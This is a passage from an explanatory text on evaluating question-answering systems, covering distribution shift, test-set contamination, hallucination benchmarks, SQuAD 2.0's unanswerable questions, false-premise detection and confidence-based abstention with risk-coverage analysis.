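Model A's SQuAD score, for instance, is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 50 = 78. From each model to the next better one, scores rise by 6 points on SQuAD and 8 on the other set, so the three models lie on a straight line and the better ones lose less accuracy on the other set. The study uses the mixture only as an illustration, since real tests contain more than two kinds of example.

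Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, prove that the similarity between models leads to a linear trend between their accuracies on two tests, unless the change between the tests is large. If two models each got 80% of questions right and their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions. Real models agree more often than independent errors would imply, because the same examples tend to be difficult for them.

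The rule can also fail because of the training data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels, together with features that have nothing to do with the right answer, can reverse the correlation. The models that score best on data similar to their training data may then score worst on data from other sources. This can happen because a model can fit a mislabelled example by relying on irrelevant features, which may do no harm on similar data but can cause errors when the source changes.

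A good out-of-domain score does not prove that a model reads well. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) compares how popular question answering models rank by their scores on other question sets and by how little they depend on shortcuts. It finds the same types of shortcut in different question sets, so a model that depends on a shortcut in SQuAD can use it to do well on a second set too. Testing on more sources therefore does not replace tests such as AddSent, which deliberately break the shortcut.

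### When the test may be in the training data

All these comparisons depend on researchers knowing what a model was trained on. A Reddit post is clearly new material for a model trained on SQuAD. But language models are trained on much of the public web, including Wikipedia, news, forum posts and product reviews, so switching between these sources may no longer test them on text outside their training data.

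The training data may contain the test itself, which is called test-set contamination. This can raise a model's score by letting it recall answers it would not have worked out. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search tool for very large text collections and reports a search of three such collections for passages from 24 widely used tests. The search found non-trivial overlap for 12 of the tests.

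Overlap with training data does not by itself show how much a score has risen. If a model has trained only on the Wikipedia paragraph behind a SQuAD question, it still has to find the answer, but if it has trained on the question and answer together, it may only need to reproduce the answer. SQuAD's development questions, which many studies use, are online with their answers, while its test questions are private. The four test sets by Miller and colleagues are also public. Their "new" Wikipedia articles were new to the systems of 2020, but a model from 2026 may have trained on both the articles and the questions.

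One solution is to repeat their experiment with text published after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. *EpiQAL* (2026), a test of reasoning about epidemiology, includes such a check. It uses new questions generated from 96 research articles on tropical diseases published in March 2026, after the release of 13 of the 14 models tested. The models' rankings on the old and new questions were very similar, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.96 on the three parts of the test.

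This is good evidence that memorisation did not decide the ranking. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because the ranking would also have stayed the same if contamination had raised every model's score by ten points. Mistral Large's exact match score fell from 90.1 to 87.5 on one part and from 64.4 to 58.6 on another, but rose from 68.5 to 72.0 on the third. Changes this small and uneven do not suggest that the model memorised much.

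### Rare and specialist facts

For a model trained on much of the web, how often a fact appears in the training data may matter more than the style of the text around it. Questions about well-documented facts are now easy with a search engine. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with web search answered 95.1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, correctly. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

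Fan and colleagues built a harder test, HalluHard, from material that the web covers less thoroughly. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The questions on research papers came from papers published up to 2023, half of which had only 5 to 30 citations. The papers are old enough for the models to have seen them in training, but the web has little else about those that are rarely cited.

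After the tested model answers an opening question, a second language model reads the exchange and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. Another model then extracts individual claims, looks up each source, and checks whether it exists as cited and whether its text supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination, a plausible statement without support. Programming responses are judged as a whole and fail if they contain an invented package, import or function call.

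The table gives the percentage of claims, or of responses in programming, that failed:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

A true claim fails if the model cites a source that does not contain it, so these percentages are not the share of false statements. In a check of ten responses with over 120 claims, the automatic judge agreed with human judges 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

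Web search mainly helped the models cite real sources. On the research questions, it cut the share of faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. But 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Claude's still went beyond the cited source. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, although SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time. A paper's title appears in many places online, but its details are often only in the full text, which in many cases is a PDF that the models could not open from the search results.

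Models also repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first answers later in the same conversation. In the three subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about real but obscure items, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. They used the same wording to ask about artworks and papers they had invented. The models more often declined to give a definite answer when the item was invented, and more often made up an answer when it was real but obscure.

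Fan and colleagues suggest this is probably because an invented title matches nothing in the training data, while an obscure real one leaves a faint trace. The trace makes the question look answerable without supplying the details, and a guess has some chance of being right. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* calls this a "dangerous middle zone", in which a model fills the gaps with the most likely details. A user who tests a chatbot by asking about something fictitious may therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

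The newest models can be much more cautious about specialist facts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Its main score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not abstentions, so a score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Only three models scored above zero when the test appeared in November 2025. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the lowest hallucination rates on the current version as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A model can lower this rate by abstaining more often, so these figures reflect how readily a model abstains more than how much it knows. They also come from direct questions, which do not test whether a model can write a long answer and cite sources that support it.

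## Questions the passage does not answer

A reader built for the original SQuAD always returns a span, and its training does not teach it when to reject one. The network gives each position k in the passage a raw score a(k) and converts the raw scores into start probabilities:

s(k) = exp(a(k)) / Σ exp(a(i))

The sum runs over every position i. Adding the same number to all the raw scores multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. The training loss therefore depends only on the differences between the raw scores, and training does not set a raw score at which a span counts as good enough.

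If a question asks which company started in 1992, and the only company in the passage started in 1985, a question-answering model will probably still answer with that company.

### SQuAD 2.0

SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 unanswerable questions about the original SQuAD paragraphs, so the passage no longer always contains the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues showed crowdworkers each paragraph with its existing questions. The workers wrote up to five new questions that the paragraph could not answer, and highlighted a plausible but wrong answer to each. They had about seven minutes per paragraph.

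The unanswerable questions had to be about people and things in the paragraph, because a system could otherwise spot them by their low word overlap with the paragraph. The plausible answer keeps a system from succeeding by abstaining whenever the paragraph contains nothing of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, but doesn't name the treaty. A worker asked for the treaty's name, and the plausible answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

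Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 of these questions by what made them unanswerable:

| Type | Share | The passage | The question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | 21% | Gives the sea level projection in the Third Assessment Report | Asks for the projection in the fourth |
| Antonym | 20% | The dinosaurs' extinction let rainforests spread | Asks whose extinction made rainforests decline |
| Mutual exclusion | 15% | BSkyB waived a charge for customers with two or more premium channels | Asks what BSkyB gave away unconditionally |
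| Negation | 9% | Some hospital pharmacies outsource risky preparations | Asks what pharmacies have never outsourced |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville, then returned and held it | Asks after which battle they left for good |
| Other missing information | 24% | A 2011 study named the bacterium behind the Black Death | Asks who discovered the bacterium |

The remaining 7% were answerable after all. If the same error rate holds across the whole test set, a perfect reader would lose about 3.5 points, because half of the test questions are labelled "unanswerable".

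Unanswerable questions are much easier to detect when a program generates them than when people write them. The best model in the 2018 paper scored 67.6 F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, which uses human-written questions. It scored 83.0 when the unanswerable questions came from other paragraphs of the same article, and 89.6 when a program created them by swapping names, numbers and antonyms by rule.

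### The no-answer threshold

The readers Rajpurkar and colleagues tested predict the probability that a question is unanswerable, and abstain when it exceeds a threshold. Suppose a reader gives two answerable questions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and two unanswerable ones 0.3 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly answers the question at 0.3. With a threshold of 0.2, it abstains on both unanswerable questions but also on the answerable one at 0.4. No threshold gets all four right, because the answerable question at 0.4 has a higher score than the unanswerable one at 0.3.

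The team chose the threshold that gave each reader its highest F1 on the development set. This worked slightly better than returning the most probable option. One possible reason is that only a third of the training questions are unanswerable, so a reader that has learned this proportion abstains too rarely on a test where half the questions are unanswerable.

On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0. A system that always abstains therefore gets 48.9 F1 on the test set, compared with 66.3 for the best system and 89.5 for people. The best system's design had scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1, only 5.4 points behind people. When the best system answered an unanswerable question, it gave exactly the plausible but wrong answer planted in the passage 55% of the time. People who answered an unanswerable question gave the planted answer 46% of the time, so these answers misled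 them too.

The gap closed within a year. On 20 March 2019, a combination of BERT-based models passed the human score on both measures on the SQuAD leaderboard, with 87.147 exact match and 89.474 F1. The human F1 was 89.452, so the F1 lead equalled about two questions out of 8,862. The top entry, from June 2021, has an F1 of 93.214.

### Does the skill transfer?

A reader that has learned to reject near misses should also cope better with distractor sentences. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested this by training BERT and two of its successors on each version of SQuAD. They then added sentences much like those of Jia and Liang to passages that did contain the answer. The average F1 scores of the three models were:

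| Training data | No distractor | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 90.5 | 67.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 83.0 | 57.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0, abstention switched off | 90.4 | 73.5 |

When readers can abstain, training on SQuAD 2.0 seems to make distractors more harmful. For 15% to 20% of the questions, the distractor changed a correct answer to "no answer". The readers had apparently learned to reject the added sentence, but then abstained instead of returning to the sentence that answered the question. When Tran and colleagues made them give their best span, they beat the readers trained on SQuAD 1.1 by almost six points. The advantage was smaller on five other question sets, where they averaged 42.3 with distractors, compared with 39.3 for the readers trained on SQuAD 1.1. However, a developer can switch abstention off only when every question is known to have an answer.

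Tran and colleagues suspected that the readers look for the one sentence most like the question and check only that. To test this, they added sentences to the passages that repeat the question with "not" before an adjective. One question asks what choice is typically left independent, and the added sentence says that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". The average F1 of the readers trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 83.4 to 24.6. For about 40% of the questions, the readers switched from a correct answer to "no answer", although the passage still contained the correct answer.

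In *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, Tran and Kretchmar (2024) trace these failures to two features of the training. The first is that BERT-based readers treat "no answer" as one more candidate answer. They are usually trained to select a special marker at the start of the input when a question is unanswerable, and they abstain when that marker outscores every real span.

Tran and Kretchmar added a second loss that judges each position separately. It converts the raw score a(k) into

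σ(a(k)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(k)))

and pushes this value towards 1 at the correct start and towards 0 everywhere else. End positions get the same treatment, with raw scores b(k). Adding a constant to all the scores now changes the loss, so zero acquires a meaning. The reader abstains if the highest sum a(i) + b(j) over all spans is negative.

The second feature is that every training question has at most one answer. A model can learn from this to decide on the basis of a single contradictory sentence. Tran and Kretchmar therefore gave about 20% of the answerable training questions a second, artificial answer.

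Three models trained on SQuAD 2.0 were also tested on SQuAD AGent, whose unanswerable questions resemble those that arise when a search returns the wrong passage. With the usual training, the models abstained on 76% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions but only 47% of AGent's. With both changes to the training, they abstained on 81% and 66%. Part of this gain could come from the models abstaining more often on all questions, since F1 on SQuAD's answerable questions fell from 83.3 to 78.4. But on another set, ACE-whQA, abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 14 to 18 points and F1 on answerable ones hardly changed.

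The new loss alone accounted for most of the gain on AGent but did not protect against added sentences. With the new loss and the artificial answers together, F1 on passages with the "not" sentences rose from 29.7 to 62.0. Models trained on AGent still transferred poorly to SQuAD 2.0, abstaining on only 27% of its unanswerable questions with the usual training and 34% with the new method.

### Questions that turn out to have no answer

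The people who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions knew that the passage did not contain the answer. Outside such a test, a question usually goes unanswered because the search found the wrong page or because the question is unclear. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) studied these cases in Natural Questions and in TyDi QA, a similar dataset with questions written by native speakers of 11 languages. Annotators had searched a single Wikipedia page for each question, and they found no paragraph with the answer for half of the training questions in Natural Questions and 60% of those in TyDi QA.

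Asai and Choi examined 450 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and found these causes:

- 38% were too vague or badly formed, such as "the judds love can build a bridge album".
- 25% asked for a fact that the page lacked, such as the DVD release date of a television series.
- 20% needed a longer explanation than any one paragraph gave, such as the difference between two breeds of mountain dog.
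- 8% had an answer on the page that the annotator had missed.
- 6% required facts from several paragraphs.
- 3% had a false premise, such as a question about the Harry Potter film of 2008, a year in which none came out.

Many of these questions can be answered from a page other than the one provided. When Asai and Choi searched for the missing facts themselves, about three-quarters of the answers they found were on websites outside Wikipedia. In the five TyDi QA languages they examined, missing facts accounted for 50% to 74% of the unanswerable questions, and many of the answers were on another Wikipedia page. A system that can search again should therefore do so before it abstains.

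These questions were also harder to recognise as unanswerable. The table shows the percentage of questions each method correctly labelled as answerable or unanswerable. The readers differ between columns, so small differences mean little.

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commoner label | 50.0 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| Model that sees only the question | 63.0 | 72.7 | 70.2 |
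| Reader that also sees the text | 94.1 | 82.5 | 79.4 |
| Agreement between two annotators | – | 78.9 | 86.9 |

Giving models the passage as well as the question raised scores by 31 points on SQuAD 2.0 but by only about 10 on the other two datasets. Uncertain labels are part of the difficulty, since two annotators disagreed on about a fifth of the Natural Questions. Word overlap also misled reader models. When asked who sang "Angel of My Life", one confidently answered Billy Joel because the page was about his song "My Life".

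Much of these readers' error came from misjudging whether to answer. When Asai and Choi gave one of them the correct paragraph and indicated whether the question had a short answer, its F1 on short answers rose from 57.4 to 68.3. A single human annotator scored 57.5.

In some newer tests, the wording of a question still indicates whether it has an answer. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) examined SelfAware, a test without passages that mixes factual questions with unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. Given one question of each kind, a simple classifier that used only their wording identified the unanswerable one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could therefore do well on SelfAware by recognising the style of the unanswerable questions.

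### Questions with a false premise

Abstaining is a poor response to a question with a false premise, because the person asking would learn more from a correction. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, attributed about 21% of the unanswerable questions in Natural Questions to unverifiable premises. In their user study, people preferred responses that explained the problem with the premise to those existing systems were designed to give. Asai and Choi's figure of 3% is much lower, probably because they counted only false premises.

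False premises are common when people ask about things they don't understand. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) contains 8,466 questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. Annotators used the most upvoted reply to judge whether each question had a false premise, and found that about a quarter did. Some of these premises are explicit. For example, one user asked "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", but power plants do not store current. Others are implicit. Another user asked how anything can move if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, wrongly assuming that both forces act on the same object.

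Yu and colleagues measured detection with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "false premise" and "no false premise". A model that read only the question scored 66.9, and the best model that also searched Wikipedia scored 67.1. The search often returned pages on the right topic that did not address the mistaken belief. A model that saw the upvoted reply scored 75.6.

On CREPE, people who could search the web but not see the forum reply scored only 70.9. About 43% of their errors were cases where annotators could reasonably disagree about what the question assumed or whether the mistake was worth correcting. A perfect score would therefore partly reflect agreement with one forum's readers.

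Wagner tested five open language models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 CREPE questions, half with false premises. The models' confidence in their answers was almost useless for telling the two halves apart. Given one question from each half, it ranked the pair correctly 49% to 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. Such confidence mostly reflects whether a model would answer an answerable question correctly, not whether the question's premise is sound. Asking the models directly about the premise gave 64% to 67% for four of them and 43% for the fifth, which labelled nearly every question sound.

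A small classifier trained on the models' internal activity ranked 69% to 73% of pairs correctly, compared with 59% for one that used only the words of the question. Telling a model to check premises led it to challenge sound ones as well as false ones. When Wagner used the classifier to choose which questions got this instruction, the share of justified challenges tripled.

Methods designed to handle false premises also tend to challenge sound questions, which undermines them. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested such methods on four question sets, including CREPE, (QA)² and Cancer-Myth. (QA)² consists of real search queries and, according to *PreWoMe* (2023), has 570 evaluation questions, half with false premises. For Cancer-Myth, a language model wrote questions based on common myths about cancer, and physicians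 checked them.

A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5. For questions with a false premise, 1 means the answer ignored or repeated the premise, and 5 means it fully corrected the premise. For sound questions, 1 means the answer wrongly claimed that the question had a false premise, and 5 means it treated the question normally. The grade for sound questions does not measure whether the answer is correct.

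With web search but no special method, Google's Gemini 3 Flash fully corrected 82% of the false premises in (QA)² and treated 99% of the sound questions normally. It fully corrected only 29% on Cancer-Myth, where the premises are more specialised and easier to believe.

Making the model first decide whether a question contained a false assumption raised that figure to 92%, but it then rejected 94% of the sound questions outright. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found false premises in about 13%. They therefore weighted the average grades F, for false premises, and T, for sound questions, as

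overall grade = 0.13 × F + 0.87 × T

Their published results for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth, without documents or web search, give these averages:

| Method | False premises (F) | Sound questions (T) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| First deciding whether an assumption is false | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |

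With these grades, the second method would beat direct answering only if more than 60% of questions had false premises. It would rank first on a test made up entirely of such questions. The tuned prompt did much better, correcting half of the false premises with little loss on sound questions, so the trade-off is not always severe. The formula also gives the same weight to challenging a sound question as to missing a false premise. For cancer patients, missing a false premise may be worse, and Wang and colleagues expect false premises to be more common in medical questions than in ordinary chats.

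They traced most of the needless challenges to fact-checking. Given a list of premises from Cancer-Myth and no documents, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. It accepted 74% of the true premises in a set of simple facts about people and things. Web search did not help with the cancer premises, and when the model reasoned before its verdict, it accepted only 22% of the true ones.

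## Confidence and abstention on unfamiliar questions

A system should also abstain when the passage does contain the answer but the system would probably get it wrong, as often happens with out-of-domain questions. In selective prediction, a system gives each answer a confidence score and returns the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. The operator chooses the threshold, so a hospital, where mistakes can do serious harm, can use the same model as a quiz app but set a higher threshold.

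### Risk and coverage

Two numbers describe how a system performs at a given threshold:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk as well. The risk-coverage curve shows the risk at every level of coverage.

Suppose a reader trained on SQuAD gets ten questions, five from SQuAD and five from another dataset. The table lists its answers from most to least confident. Each row gives the coverage and risk when the threshold is set to that row's confidence.

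| Confidence | Question from | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | SQuAD | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.92 | Other | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | SQuAD | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.85 | Other | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.80 | SQuAD | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.75 | Other | Wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 0.70 | SQuAD | Right | 70% | 29% |
| 0.60 | SQuAD | Wrong | 80% | 38% |
| 0.50 | Other | Right | 90% | 33% |
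| 0.40 | Other | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

If the answers must be at least 80% accurate, the risk can be at most 20%. The lowest threshold that achieves this is 0.80, at which the reader answers half the questions.

The reader answers four of the five SQuAD questions correctly but only two of the other five, and its confidence does not fully reflect this difference. Subtracting 0.2 from its confidence on the other five would move two wrong answers down the confidence ranking, so the reader could answer six questions with one error. Subtracting 0.2 from all ten scores would not help, because selective prediction depends only on how the answers are ranked.

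*Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering* (Kamath, 2020) describes the ideal curve, on which risk stays at zero until the system has given all its right answers. In the example, the system could then answer 60% of the questions without any errors, or 70% with one. The area under the curve is roughly the average risk across all thresholds. It is about 22% for the ranking in the table, 16% after the correction and 11% for the ideal ranking.

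### A SQuAD reader on mixed questions

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on mixtures of 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 questions from one of five other datasets: NewsQA, Natural Questions, HotpotQA, SearchQA or TriviaQA (quiz questions with text from the web). Every question had an answer in its passage.

Some of the methods also used 2,000 questions from a third dataset, which represent unfamiliar questions that a developer can foresee. The unfamiliar questions in the test represent those that nobody foresaw. Kamath and colleagues averaged their results over all 20 ways of choosing the two unfamiliar datasets.

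The reader's answers exactly matched the reference on 80.95% of SQuAD questions. On the five other datasets, its accuracy ranged from 17.98% on SearchQA to 48.43% on TriviaQA, with the other three between 40% and 45%. Abstaining on every out-of-domain question would therefore discard many correct answers. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this with a classifier that estimated whether a question came from SQuAD. When they used its estimate as the confidence score, coverage at 80% accuracy was only 37.9%.

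They compared this with three ways of measuring confidence in the answer itself:

- **Top probability.** The confidence is the probability of the span that the reader selects.
- **Test-time dropout.** Dropout switches off random parts of a network, usually only during training. Here the reader answers each question 30 times with different parts switched off. The confidence is either the average probability of the selected span or a score that falls as this probability varies more between runs.
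- **A calibrator.** A second model predicts whether the reader's answer is right. Kamath and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its seven features are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the reader's five highest probabilities.

They trained the calibrator on 1,600 SQuAD questions that the reader had not seen in training and 1,600 questions from the third dataset. They used another 400 from each to choose its settings. The table gives the percentage of questions the system could answer while staying at least 80% or 90% accurate:

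| Confidence from | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Top probability, reader also trained on the third dataset | 51.8 | 22.8 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Dropout, average probability | 57.5 | 29.6 |
| Calibrator with dropout features | 60.0 | 35.0 |
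| Best possible | 74.9 | 66.6 |

The last row follows from the reader's accuracy, which averaged 59.9% across the mixtures. A perfect ranking would put all the right answers first, followed by wrong ones until they made up 20% of the answers given, for a coverage of 59.9 / 0.8 = 74.9%.

The calibrator raised coverage at 80% accuracy by almost eight points, less than a third of the possible gain. Most of the improvement came from using a calibrator at all, since the third dataset contributed only 2.4 points. Averaging over dropout runs needed no extra training data and did slightly better than the basic calibrator, but it requires running the reader 30 times per question.

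### Why the top probability misleads

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 60% of its answers with a confidence of 0.6 are correct. At a top probability of about 0.6, Kamath and colleagues' model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but 45% of the time on out-of-domain questions. A single confidence threshold treats both groups alike, so the model gives too many wrong answers to out-of-domain questions when it should abstain.

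The reader's probabilities on SQuAD are lower than its accuracy, partly because of the scoring. Each training question has one reference answer, while test questions usually have several, so an answer is more likely to be marked correct in testing than in training. When the researchers counted only one reference answer per question, the reader's probabilities matched its accuracy on SQuAD but were still too high outside it.

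At 80% overall accuracy, 62% of the questions answered with the top-probability rule came from SQuAD. The reader answered 92% of those correctly and 58% of the rest. With the calibrator, the SQuAD share rose to 68%. The calibrator's advantage almost disappeared when all or none of the test questions came from SQuAD, because any error in the reader's confidence then affected all questions similarly.

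Removing the five probabilities cut the calibrator's coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 24.6%, and removing passage length cut it to 51.7%. Longer passages contain more candidate answers, so their length can indicate difficulty. Typical lengths also differ between datasets, so length may help the calibrator identify which dataset a question came from. That would be less useful with real users, whose questions do not come from a handful of datasets.

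The choice of the third dataset also mattered. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use text from the web, each helped with the other, but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA's multi-step questions. When developers have examples of the questions that users will ask, it is better to train the reader on them. In that case, the area under the curve was 16.35 for the top-probability rule and 17.87 for the calibrator, compared with 20.54 and 18.47 in the main experiment.

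### Why training on SQuAD 2.0 hardly helps

When Kamath and colleagues replaced their reader with one trained on SQuAD 2.0, and so trained to abstain, results on unfamiliar questions barely changed. The area under the curve, where lower is better, fell from 18.47 to 18.38 with the calibrator and rose from 20.54 to 20.81 with the top-probability rule.

They also tried using low confidence to identify SQuAD 2.0 questions that had no answer. This gave an exact match score of 53.1 with the top probability and 54.0 with the calibrator, barely above the 48.9 from always choosing the more common label.

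Detecting unanswerable questions and abstaining on unfamiliar ones require different judgments. SQuAD 2.0 trains a model to detect when a passage does not answer the question, but an unfamiliar question may be answerable from its passage. The model then has to predict when its own answer is likely to be wrong, and the labels in SQuAD 2.0 contain no information about the model's errors.

### Errors that were valid answers

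Kamath and colleagues inspected the calibrator's worst errors by hand. They sampled 100 wrong answers from the 1,000 with the highest confidence, and 100 right answers from the 1,000 withheld answers with the lowest confidence. They did this for two tests in which the third dataset was NewsQA.

Exact match wrongly rejected many of the confident "errors": 62% on TriviaQA and 34% on HotpotQA were valid alternative answers or slightly different spans. The calibrator's high confidence in these answers was therefore justified, and a system held to 80% accuracy by exact match is probably more accurate than that. The size of the difference is unknown because the sample contained only extreme cases.

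Many of the abstentions also had a reasonable explanation. On TriviaQA, 45% of the withheld answers required linking words far apart in the passage. In an example from Kamath's thesis, the model had to connect "the tire company" with "Michelin" many words earlier. Another 25% came from passages with too little evidence for the answer. On HotpotQA, 65% of the withheld answers were the only plausible span in the passage, such as the only length in a passage when the answer had to be a length. The model could have guessed these answers without combining the facts, so low confidence was appropriate.

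### How to get confidence from a language model

A language model writes its answer one token at a time and has a probability for each. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these numbers, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. Researchers therefore often use the average log probability of an answer with N tokens:

confidence = (1/N) × Σ log P(token i | question and earlier tokens)

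This score also depends on wording. A model with high confidence that the capital of France is Paris may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

Another option is to ask the model for its confidence, either as a percentage stated with the answer or as a judgement of the answer afterwards. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true", which they call P(True), as the confidence. P(True) was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt. It improved on short-answer questions when the prompt also included several other answers the model had generated.

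Instead of asking, a developer can compare several answers to the same question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, did this in three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Another language model groups answers with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question.
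3. A formula measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c, which we can approximate by the group's share of the ten answers. If all ten answers mean "Paris", the entropy is 0 however the model phrases them. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. If seven answers are KRAS G12C and three are KRAS G12D, the entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61. A system would abstain when the entropy is too high.

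The grouping can separate compatible answers. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups and treated the model as uncertain.

A developer with access to a model's internal activity can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether an answer is right. The probe does the same job as Kamath and colleagues' calibrator.

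### How the measures hold up on unfamiliar questions

Farquhar and colleagues compared these measures on six open models and five sets of questions, including SQuAD. They withheld the passages because the models made too few errors to study when given them. Semantic entropy correctly distinguished a right answer from a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% to 70% for P(True), a probe and an entropy measure that doesn't account for meaning. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

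Kadavath and colleagues had already seen this weakness in a related method. They trained a model with 52 billion parameters to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. After training on TriviaQA, the prediction ranked 86% of pairs correctly on new trivia questions, but only 61% on supplying the last word of a story and 69% on writing short programs. On the story task, the predicted chances of success were uniformly far too low. Training on those two tasks as well raised the figures to 85% and 88%.

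The method did respond sensibly to new documents. The model estimated that it had an 18% chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had not included any articles.

Even if a measure still ranks answers well, a threshold chosen on one kind of question may be wrong for another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, set thresholds for 19 measures using 500 questions from one source and then applied them to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. If a threshold should have caught 80% of the wrong answers but caught 70%, it missed its target by 10 points. The table gives the average miss in points for Llama-3-8B, a small open model:

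| Measure | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Natural Questions | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |
| Probe | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |

Semantic entropy was among the steadiest measures. With GPT-4o-mini, it missed its target by at most 6 points and the average log probability by at most 5.5, while P(True) missed by 12 to 20. Even a steady threshold can be of little use if it catches the intended share of wrong answers but also rejects many right ones. Telling a model to be confident and avoid hesitation made several measures worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, though measures based on agreement between answers were less affected.

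Some newer methods guarantee mathematically that the error rate will stay below a chosen limit. But *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, assumes that the questions used to set the threshold come from the same source as the questions users ask, so its guarantee does not cover the situation Kamath and colleagues studied, where the two sources differ.

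### The 2020 experiment with a language model

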